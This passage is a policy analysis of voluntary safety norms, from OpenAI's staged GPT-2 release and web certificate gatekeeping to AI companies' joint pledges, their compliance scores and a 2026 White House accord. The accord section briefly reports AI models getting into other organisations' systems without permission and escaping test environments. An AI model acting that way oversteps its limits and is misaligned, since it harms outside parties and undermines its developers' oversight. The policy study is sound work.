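Stable Diffusion's terms would prohibit making fake intimate images of real people. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, rather than a model developer, sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make such images.

### Withholding GPT-2

A developer can avoid relying on a licence by not publishing the model. On 14 February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a version about 8% of the full size. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale (OpenAI, 2019). It admitted that others could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion. Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic reaction was largely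 negative. Some critics accused the company of seeking publicity.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and on 20 August. By then it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, yet nobody had published a full-size version. This norm had lasted six months, although there was no penalty for breaking it. Some developers had copied OpenAI's caution. Hugging Face chose not to release a large version, and the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the larger versions of Grover, a similar model.

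Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own full-size version of GPT-2 on 22 August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the original. *OpenGPT-2* says that the students had no previous experience in language modelling and used about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google provided. It argues that many others could do the same, and that researchers needed large models to detect machine-written text. This fits the unilateralist's curse, since one group's more favourable estimate of the value of a release was enough to bring it about. The release may not have been a mistake, though, because the argument about detection was reasonable.

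Their work also made later replications easier. To train the model, the students had rebuilt OpenAI's unpublished collection of web pages. In 2023, people were still downloading their version almost 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, nearly nine months after announcing it. A full-size version had already been public for 11 weeks, so restraint had delayed public access by about six months. Outside researchers used the delay to study possible misuse. In a Cornell survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next-largest version. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

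OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November, so the delay may have prevented very little harm. Still, it had few drawbacks and produced some research. In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access to the model. Withholding the weights was now part of its business as well as a safety measure, so the company had a much stronger reason to continue.

### Image generators in 2022

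OpenAI was similarly cautious with DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. It first gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in spring 2022, then admitted about 1,000 people a week. It rejected uploads of realistic faces to prevent faked pictures of real people. Google Research described a similar system, Imagen, but decided not to release its code or a public demonstration.

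The start-up Stability AI took a different approach, giving Stable Diffusion to just over a thousand researchers in mid-August, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). The model leaked before the public release, and ActuIA reports that 4chan users made nude images with it. Sharing a file with so many people is risky even if nearly all of them are careful. If each of 1,000 recipients had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%.

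Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public on 22 August 2022, and the model ran on most recent home computers. Its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described two safeguards, a responsible-AI licence and a filter that removed some unwanted images. Users could turn the filter off because they ran the software on their own machines.

Access controls had provided a delay of between four and five months, counting from DALL·E 2's first preview in April. OpenAI then relaxed two of its restrictions. It allowed users to upload faces around 19 September, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022) reported, and dropped its waiting list on 28 September, 37 days after Stable Diffusion's release.

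The timing suggests competitive pressure but doesn't prove it. *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (OpenAI, 2022) attributed the end of the waiting list to better filters and lessons from real use. OpenAI had also opened DALL·E to a much larger group that summer, so the waiting list would probably have ended anyway. OpenAI kept its content filters and did not publish the model's weights. The filters still made DALL·E harder to misuse, but anyone they blocked could now use Stable Diffusion.

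### Copyleft and coordinated disclosure

Some norms have lasted in open source even though software is easy to copy. Copyleft licences, the best known of which is the GNU General Public License, let people use a program for any purpose but require anyone who distributes an altered version to offer its source code under the same terms. A company that ignores this condition loses its permission to copy the program, and the author can sue for copyright infringement. In 2008 an American appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* that authors could enforce an open-source licence's conditions through copyright law.

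Breaches of copyleft licences are easier to find than forbidden uses of software. Outsiders can examine a product that a company sells, and programmers have had decades to build tools that recognise copyleft code. Companies also benefit from complying, because those that share their improvements can use other people's.

Jewitt and colleagues found that copyleft labels were kept in 39% of the steps from an AI model to an application, about nine times the rate for AI licences, but in only 0.9% of the steps from a dataset to a model trained on it. Software developers are used to copyleft, whereas it is legally unclear whether a model counts as a modified copy of its training data. The difference suggests that copyleft depends as much on law and established practice as on the wording of the licence.

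Copyleft licences made up only about 6% of the licences in the applications that Jewitt and colleagues examined in 2025, while permissive licences made up 91%. Developers who dislike copyleft terms can usually choose another program.

Coordinated disclosure has less support from the law. Under this norm, a researcher who finds a security flaw tells the software's maker privately and waits before publishing the flaw. Google's Project Zero team, for example, normally allows 90 days. The maker gets time to prepare a fix, and the researcher gets public credit and sometimes a payment. A maker that does nothing risks having the flaw published while its customers are still exposed.

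In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that directs internet users to websites. Several competing software makers kept it secret for months and released their fixes together on 8 July. The details leaked about two weeks later, before Kaminsky had planned to publish them, but the secret had only needed to last until users could install the fixes. Not all researchers follow this norm of keeping a flaw secret until it can be fixed, and some sell flaws to governments or criminals instead.

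Howard's title compared GPT-2 to a "zero-day", a flaw that attackers can exploit before a fix exists. Delay is more useful in computer security, where the maker can usually repair the flaw, than it was for GPT-2, because OpenAI had no equivalent repair for convincing fake text.

### What hosting sites can remove

Hosting sites can enforce a restriction by deleting files, which an author's licence cannot do. In 2023 a Danish rights group forced the withdrawal of Books3, a dataset of about 197,000 books from a pirate library, but developers had already trained models on it. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned models designed to imitate real people. Users then uploaded thousands of the removed models to Hugging Face.

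Such removals make files harder to find and may deter casual users. They don't delete copies on private computers, and one permissive host is enough to make a file available again. Payment companies could pressure Civitai because it needed their services, but a volunteer sharing files for free doesn't need them.

Copyleft and coordinated disclosure have survived among huge numbers of potential producers, so a large number of producers doesn't by itself destroy a voluntary norm. Both norms benefit people who comply, and outsiders can often see when a company has broken copyleft or ignored a reported flaw. Both can also survive some violations. If one company hides its changes to a copyleft program, everyone else's shared code remains available. By contrast, a ban on harmful uses offers little to the person tempted to break it and often covers what people do in private. If one person can cause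 the harm alone, a single violator with a copy is enough to defeat the ban.

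## Industries where common rules held among many producers

Self-regulation is harder for website certificates than for copyleft or coordinated disclosure, because one careless issuer can endanger any site on the web. Dozens of organisations issue certificates, and basic ones have been free since 2015, yet the rules have become stricter.

### How a website proves its identity

When someone visits their bank's website, the browser must check that it has reached the bank and not a thief's copy. The site sends a certificate, a small file in which an organisation called a certificate authority confirms that the site's encryption key belongs to that web address. Each major browser relies on a list of trusted authorities, called a root store, which the maker of the browser or operating system maintains. If a certificate doesn't trace back to an authority on the list, the visitor sees a warning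 instead of the site.

*Certificate Root Stores* (2021) explains that a malicious authority on the list could in theory impersonate any website, including one that had never bought a certificate from it. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, created false certificates for Google's sites, and someone used them to spy on people in Iran. This is weakest-link harm, since the weakest authority determines the security of certificates, as Aas, Barnes and colleagues write in *Let's Encrypt*.

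The common rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers. They specify, for example, how to check who controls a web address and when to cancel a certificate. A new rule needs two-thirds of the votes cast by authorities and more than half of those cast by browser makers.

### Free certificates and shorter lifetimes

In 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 for a one-year certificate covering one web address. That December a non-profit opened Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates automatically. By January 2019 it had more valid certificates in use than all other authorities combined. By late 2025 it was often issuing ten million a day, according to the Internet Security Research Group's *10 years* (2025). W3Techs' *Market share quarterly trends for SSL certificate authorities* (2026) put its share at 67% in May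 2026.

Becoming an authority remained expensive even after certificates became free. Let's Encrypt needed secure buildings, round-the-clock staff and regular audits. It also needed an established authority to vouch for it, because browsers would otherwise have rejected its certificates. Buying an existing authority's place on the lists would have cost an estimated $1–8 million. Let's Encrypt's own entry did not reach all the major lists until August 2018. Newcomers still have to apply. Wilson (2026), in *Mozilla News*, counted 30 requests at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, of which only one had recently been approved.

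Anyone with free software can generate a certificate, but it is little use for fraud if browsers reject it. The companies that keep the lists of trusted authorities therefore decide who becomes a capable producer. In the forum's votes on certificate lifetimes, 33 authorities took part in 2019 and 30 in 2025, which gives no sign of a large influx of newcomers. The case shows that rules can tighten among about 30 producers when a free rival appears, but not that they would survive among 3,000. The free rival did not force a price war, since the five largest sellers were charging as much as before or more for the same certificates in 2019.

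The dispute over certificate lifetimes shows who had the power to tighten the rules. A certificate is accurate when an authority issues it, but the web address may later change hands or a thief may steal the key. Cancelling the certificate early works poorly because browsers can't always get reliable information about cancellations. A shorter lifetime limits the damage but makes customers renew more often.

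| Proposal | Authorities for | Authorities against | Authorities abstaining | Browser makers for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: from 825 days to about a year | 11 | 20 | 2 | 7 of 7 |
| 2025: from 398 days to 47, in steps | 25 | 0 | 5 | 4 of 4 |

The first proposal failed, as the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) records. A few months later Apple acted alone, announcing that from September 2020 its products would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days. *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F* (Coclin, 2020) adds that Apple would treat issuing one as a violation and could stop trusting the authority that did so. Few websites would accept a certificate that failed on iPhones, so Apple had in effect overruled the 20 authorities that voted no.

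According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), no authority opposed the much shorter limit of 47 days. At least six that had voted no in 2019, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, now voted yes. The spread of automatic renewal since 2019 may have persuaded them, but they had also seen that a browser maker could impose a limit without a vote. In a statement copied in Scott Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, TWCA, a Taiwanese authority that abstained, objected that going from 100 days to 47 was too drastic and might lead some sites to give up encryption. The maximum fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

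*WebPKI and governance of Trust* (2023) treats the forum as an example of private companies providing a global collective good. The 2019 vote suggests that the certificate authorities would have provided less of that good if the browser makers could not have acted alone.

### The removal of Symantec and Entrust

In January 2017 a post on a public mailing list drew attention to questionable certificates from Symantec, whose brands included VeriSign, GeoTrust and Thawte. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) reports that investigators then found Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security weaknesses at those organisations. Google decided to phase out Chrome's trust in Symantec's old system by October 2018. Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, a rival.

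Aas and colleagues tracked the certificates on 141,000 popular websites. In January 2018, 17,215 of these sites used Symantec, GeoTrust or Thawte certificates. A year later, 561 did, and DigiCert's total had risen from 7,419 to 20,811.

In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from November, citing six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve (*Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, 2024). Mozilla and Apple also withdrew their trust, according to *Bringing Stability to an Uncertain World* (Nelson, 2025), an appeal to Entrust's customers from its competitor DigiCert. By the end of January 2025, Entrust had sold its public certificate business to Sectigo (Entrust, 2025).

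### Why a few browser makers could discipline many authorities

Chrome has about 78% of the browser market, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory*. If Chrome stops trusting a bank's certificate authority, the bank can't ask most of its customers to change browsers, so it changes authorities. Chrome kept accepting Entrust certificates issued before the deadline, which gave websites time to switch, so the penalty fell mostly on Entrust. Browser makers can punish a careless authority without lowering the standards of the others, unlike producers who can punish a careless rival only by becoming careless too.

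Violations are also unusually easy to find. Authorities record new certificates in public logs through a system called Certificate Transparency, and anyone can search the logs for mistakes. Unmitigated Risk analysed 1,690 breaches of the rules recorded in Mozilla's public tracker from 2014 to 2025. The organisations that run the trusted lists had found 52% of them, automated outside tools 14%, and the authorities themselves only 9%. Responsible Care, which at first relied on members' reports about themselves, had no comparable check.

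A simple model shows how a gatekeeper changes the effect of numbers. Suppose an authority earns a profit of v a year, cutting corners adds g a year, and the gatekeeper has a probability d each year of catching and permanently removing an authority that cuts corners. With a discount factor of δ, following the rules pays if

g/v ≤ δd/(1 − δ).

The number of authorities does not appear in the formula, because an offender loses its own business, not just a share of the industry's joint profit. But the number matters if the gatekeeper has limited staff. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the gatekeeper can thoroughly investigate ten authorities a year, chooses them at random and always catches an offender it investigates.

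| Authorities | Chance of removal each year for an offender | Extra profit needed before cheating pays |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 450% of normal profit |
| 200 | 5% | 45% |
| 2,000 | 0.5% | 4.5% |

There are already signs of this strain. Unmitigated Risk found that Mozilla's staff engaged with 79% of recorded violations in 2017 but only 8% in 2025, while the number of violations roughly doubled. Google's Chrome team engaged with 18% in 2025. Microsoft, which trusts more root certificates than any other company, made no recorded comments on any of the 1,690 cases. Punishment is also slow, with a median of 3.2 years between an authority's first recorded incident and its removal among the 16 removals in the data.

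The certificate industry is therefore only a partial exception to the claim that voluntary rules weaken as the number of producers grows. There are many authorities, but only four browser makers voted in 2025, and Apple had shown that one of them could be enough to enforce a rule. Authorities didn't have to trust one another to keep the rules. If the browser market split into 50 companies of similar size, a rejected authority might find enough lenient browser makers to stay in business.

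### Nuclear operators as one another's hostages

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Shares in electric utilities fell across the industry, according to research that Barnett and King cite. Later that year the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman explained why: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Barnett and King take the remark from Joseph Rees's 1994 book on the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*.

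Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator in the United States has to contribute, even those with perfect safety records. The maximum is now more than $150 million per reactor.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each nuclear plant about every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, watches the operators at work, and INPO then grades the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives learn how they compare with their peers, so a poor grade is embarrassing. It also costs money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

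Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows that embarrassment was not always enough. INPO's inspectors had criticised the plant for years, but its owner did too little in response. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that its management was at fault, and senior executives left. Peer pressure worked much better once the regulator had shown it would act.

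American plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the 1990s than in 1980, but the regulator had tightened its own rules over the same period, so INPO can't have caused all of the improvement. Inspectors also missed serious problems. Neither INPO nor the regulator had caught the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

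INPO's members include every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States, a few dozen at most. In laboratory markets, groups of just four or five usually fail to cooperate when they cannot talk. But a new nuclear operator needs a federal licence, billions of dollars and years of construction, and Barnett and King wrote in 2008 that regulators had approved no new plant since Three Mile Island. INPO never had to absorb a rush of new members, so its record offers little evidence of how a rush would have affected it.

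### Conditions that the two industries share

In both industries, a producer needed approval from a body it could not avoid, whether a browser maker or the nuclear regulator. Outsiders could detect violations by checking public logs or visiting the plant. The penalty was credible because it could end the offender's business without requiring everyone else to lower their standards.

The nuclear industry also had a government regulator that could step in, which mattered because INPO could not close a plant itself. The web certificate industry seems to have needed government less, since browser makers could exclude an offender themselves. A regulator may therefore be essential only where the private gatekeeper is weak. Detection looks harder to replace, because neither a gatekeeper nor a regulator can punish conduct it doesn't know about. Two successful cases can't prove that these conditions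 are sufficient, and both industries had barriers to entry that kept the number of producers manageable.

### The gatekeepers' own interests

Browser makers have interests beyond security. Google runs both Chrome and a certificate authority, so it can remove its own competitors from Chrome's list of trusted authorities. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (Azevedo, Scheid and colleagues, 2025) found that Google's authority was the second-largest issuer for popular websites in both the European Union and the group formed by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The published reasons for removing Symantec and Entrust were serious and give no sign that Google wanted their customers, but Google wrote the policy, judged the cases and imposed the penalties.

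National governments have little say in which certificate issuers browsers trust. In 2025 Google withdrew Chrome's trust in new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese company, and Netlock, a Hungarian one. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) cites a pattern of compliance failures. Chunghwa, about 35% owned by Taiwan's transport ministry, told Focus Taiwan that it had only been late in adjusting some procedures and that no private keys had leaked. Taiwan's government had already begun adding second certificates to its websites so that they would keep working.

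After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Western certificate authorities cancelled many Russian sites' certificates because of sanctions, and the Russian government began issuing its own to get around the gatekeepers. Azevedo and colleagues report that Chrome and Firefox still don't recognise these certificates, so Russians have to use other browsers to visit those sites without warnings. A large state can bypass a gatekeeper if it is willing to separate its part of the market from the rest.

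Antitrust law restricts joint boycotts, which also limits who can act as a gatekeeper. A browser maker that sets conditions for its own product probably faces less legal risk than a group of certificate authorities that jointly shuts out a rival. But the distinction is not always clear. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* attributes Symantec's removal to a consensus across browsers, which is closer to joint action.

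### Who could act as a gatekeeper for AI

Chip makers are the most obvious candidates to enforce safety rules on AI developers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train large AI models, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. They could refuse to supply a developer that ignored the rules. But a chip maker can't normally see what a customer does with a chip after delivery, and the customer can keep using it for years or resell it. Refusing a large customer also costs the chip maker a sale, whereas Google lost little by rejecting Entrust.

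Cloud providers rent out computing power, so they can cut off a customer at any time. They know who is using thousands of chips at once, though not necessarily what model the customer is training or how dangerous it is. Their independence is doubtful because Google trains its own models, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. The largest developers can also build their own data centres.

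Insurers could demand inspections and charge careless AI developers more, as the nuclear insurer does. That works partly because American law requires reactor operators to carry insurance, but an AI developer that dislikes the terms can usually go without that cover. Insurers also have little experience of large AI accidents to base prices on, and the worst accidents could cost more than insurers could pay.

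Large buyers, such as governments and banks, could choose to buy only from developers that pass an outside audit, much as the new American rule requires federally funded researchers to buy DNA from approved suppliers. This would matter much less to companies that sell mainly to consumers or give their models away than to those that depend on such contracts.

Nobody in this group can yet both detect violations and penalize them effectively, as browser makers can. A cloud provider can impose a quick penalty but has trouble detecting a violation. A large buyer can demand evidence but controls only its own spending. A government could strengthen any of them, for example by requiring insurance or telling cloud providers which customers to check.

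Most of these controls don't work on open-weight models after release. Browsers check a site's certificate whenever someone visits, and from 2029 every new certificate will expire within 47 days, but a downloaded model doesn't expire, and its user needs no approval to run it. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but running or altering a small one may take a single computer, so neither a chip maker nor a cloud provider would notice. A person working at home also has no insurer or government contract to lose.

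Chip makers could in principle build chips that block certain models. That would not affect the chips people already own, and users could alter a model until the check no longer detected it. Gatekeepers have much more influence before release, when a developer still needs a lot of computing power and perhaps investors and customers. Gatekeepers would have to judge the model's dangers correctly then, because they could not recall copies once it was released.

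## Scorecards of the pledges AI companies made together

No one can yet shut out an AI developer the way browser makers can shut out a careless certificate authority, so the rules AI companies agree on depend mostly on their willingness to follow them. Since 2023 the companies have made four large joint pledges, none of which sets a penalty for breaking it.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House. They promised to red-team their models before release, which means attacking them to look for dangers, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to guard the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four promises were to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models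 could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that nobody set up a system to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

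The first seven companies' promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. Most of the later signers were unlikely to build such a model, so those promises would have required almost nothing of them. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had already signed the White House promises. The others were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Mistral from France, Zhipu from China, and Elon Musk's xAI.

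Their main promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. A safety framework is a company's policy on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Each company had to set the level of risk it considered intolerable, and promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Because each company chose its own level, two companies could keep the promise while applying very different standards.

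Ten of the 16 had published a framework by the time the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had one when they signed, and Naver followed in the summer of 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published theirs in the first ten days of February, although xAI's was only a draft. This timing suggests that a public deadline can make companies finish a document even when there is no penalty for missing it. Mistral and Zhipu were among the six that missed the deadline.

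Chinese companies made their own pledge in December 2024 through the AI Industry Alliance of China, a state-backed body. The 17 signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and computer systems, be more open about their models, and research the risks of advanced AI. Unlike the Seoul signatories, they did not promise to hold back a model that was too dangerous.

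The Chinese pledge had no penalties of its own, but since August 2023 Chinese rules have required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. If the signatories test their models carefully, those rules may be a bigger reason than the pledge.

### The 2025 compliance study

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House promises. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no items, each based on the promise's wording. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the item required. Leaks and news reports did not count. Two scorers separately scored every company on every item. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

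The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), Amazon and Meta (67% each), and IBM (53%). Apple scored lowest with 13%.

The first seven companies to sign averaged 69.0%, earning 145 of a possible 210 points across the individual items. The eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%, earning 107 of 240.

| Promise | Number of items | First seven signers | Next eight signers |
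|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team models | 3 | 57% | 21% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 75% | 38% |
| Guard model weights | 3 | 38% | 13% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 71% | 6% |
| Label AI-made sound and pictures | 4 | 100% | 97% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | 76% | 61% |
| Study risks to society | 4 | 71% | 41% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 43% | 33% |
| All promises | 30 | 69% | 45% |

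The two groups differ most on rewards for reporting flaws, where Adobe earned the later group's only point. Both groups scored well on labelling, but mainly because companies that made no audio or visual content automatically got full marks.

The paper gives two different averages for all 16 companies on the security of model weights, 17% in one place and 23% in another, depending on whether Palantir gets no marks or full marks. The table above uses the detailed scores, which give Palantir full marks. Giving it none would lower the later group's overall average by only about one percentage point.

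Average scores can also hide the items that matter most. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for red-teaming that covered every danger the pledge named, including biological weapons and models that copy themselves. If one badly tested model is enough to cause a disaster, the 14 companies that lacked this point matter more than the average score of just over half.

### Why the later signers scored lower

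The fall from 69% to 45% is consistent with the theory that a rule weakens as more companies join, but it does not establish it, because Wang and colleagues scored every company at the same date, when the pledge already had 16 members. If growth had weakened the rule, the first seven companies would have become less careful after the others joined. Testing this would require scores from before and after September 2023, and the study has only one set.

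New members can lower an average score without any company changing its behaviour. On the 2024 scores, the average is 69% for the first seven companies, 56% once the next eight join and 53% with Apple, while the total points earned rise from 145 to 252 and then to 256. If each point represents some reduction in a harm that adds up across companies, and the pledge caused some of the later signers' good conduct, the larger group still did more good in total. For weakest-link harm, the lowest score is a better guide. It was 37% in both of the first two groups and fell only when Apple joined.

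The later group's shorter time to act explains little of the gap in scores between the first two groups. It had more than 15 months before the scoring ended, only about two months less than the first group. Apple had about five months, which may partly explain its score.

Company size does not explain the gap either. Apple, Nvidia, IBM and Salesforce all scored far below Anthropic, which had many fewer employees.

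The scores track membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, more closely. Its six members at the end of 2024 had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership itself accounts for part of this 34-point gap, because most companies that earned credit for belonging to a group that shares information about risks did so through the Forum. But that item is worth only about three percentage points. The Forum has also published technical reports that may have helped its members comply.

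Inflection was the only one of the first seven signers outside the Forum, and it scored 37%, below the average of the companies that signed after it. This suggests that signing early made little difference by itself. But Inflection is only one company, and an unusual one, because it had largely stopped competing at the frontier by the end of 2024, after Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff that March.

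Some promises were also a poor fit for the later signers, but poorly chosen items don't account for the gap between the two averages. Wang and colleagues note that it makes little sense to ask for stronger protection of model weights from companies that mostly don't develop models. Leaving out those three items raises both averages by about the same amount, to 72% and 48%. Leaving out the labelling items instead, which were automatically given full marks, widens the gap to 64% against 37%.

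The most likely explanation is selection. The White House began with the companies building the most powerful models. These companies faced the closest scrutiny, and several already employed people to work on the models' dangers. Wang and colleagues similarly suspect that the promises were closer to what this first group was already doing. For most of the September signers, advanced models were a smaller part of the business.

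The study offers some support for the claim that companies that join later may have less reason to comply, but it is not evidence for the stronger claim that a growing membership makes existing members careless. Similarly, small chemical companies seldom joined Responsible Care. Whether the same will happen among AI developers depends on who the newcomers are, since a start-up that trains frontier models might behave more like Anthropic than like Adobe.

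### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Three of the companies had recently disclosed accidents during testing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and models from OpenAI and Meta had reached beyond their test environments.

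The Accord asks companies that train and release frontier models to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that stop models from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
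- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But none of the four layers lets companies inspect one another, as nuclear operators do.

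The companies largely wrote the Accord themselves. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* collects reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted it and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support (Stan, 2026). The companies' role is a reason to look for gaps, and the original text had no penalties or timetable. It was still stricter than the 2023 promises in one respect, because it required an outside auditor to check a company's controls.

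Like earlier voluntary rules, the Accord carried the possibility of government intervention. It includes a reference, which Basu calls vague, to laws or regulations that might eventually replace it. In October the administration's new AI task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

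These warnings had little legal force. An order from earlier in the year let developers give national security agencies early access to their most capable hacking models, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that it gave the government no authority to block a release. Consumer law might allow a penalty in some cases, since American regulators can act against a company that deceives its customers about its practices. But deception is hard to prove when a promise is as general as "protect children", one of the 2023 White House pledges.

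The Accord got its first deadlines on 3 December 2026, after the task force met with the six companies. The White House listed SpaceX instead of xAI, which SpaceX had bought. The first two columns below are based on *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The third column covers how easily an outsider could confirm that a company had met the deadline.

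| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only what the company discloses about the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and independence, if the company discloses them |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | The announcement itself |
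| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | The standards, if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a committee of independent directors to meet and check that the company is complying | Whether the company says that the meeting took place |

The last commitment is the weakest, because a company that fails to hold the meeting can say that it aimed to. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet". A company can meet the second commitment's deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on New Year's Eve, and Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline for finishing the work.

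Microsoft and Amazon sent leaders to the White House lunch where the other companies agreed to the Accord, but did not sign it. Both were among the first seven companies to sign the 2023 pledges and scored well above average for compliance, so a poor record does not explain why they did not sign. No Chinese developer signed, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose open-weight models anyone can download. Mistral did not sign either.

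Only five of the 16 companies that made the 2023 promises have joined the Accord, whose sixth member is xAI. The Biden administration recruited signers over a year and included companies with no frontier model, while the Accord grew out of a single lunch and a draft circulated beforehand. The Accord's smaller membership therefore may not mean that support fell as the number of capable developers grew. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Zuckerberg both called the Accord a start, so more companies may join.

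### What public documents cannot show

Only one of the eight White House promises, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A zero on any of the other seven can mean that a company did nothing, or that it acted but didn't disclose it. Not disclosing is sometimes sensible, since details of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them. In the detailed scores, ten of the 16 companies got zero for protecting their weights, and outsiders can't tell how many of them had good security.

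A point can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also acted against the promise. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Companies' own claims were even less reliable. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting software flaws as proof that it had kept its promise, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

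The scores also can't show what the pledge changed. Every company earned the point for describing its model's capabilities, which a company would do anyway to sell the product. Measuring the pledge's effect would require scores from before July 2023, or from similar companies that had not signed, such as Mistral.

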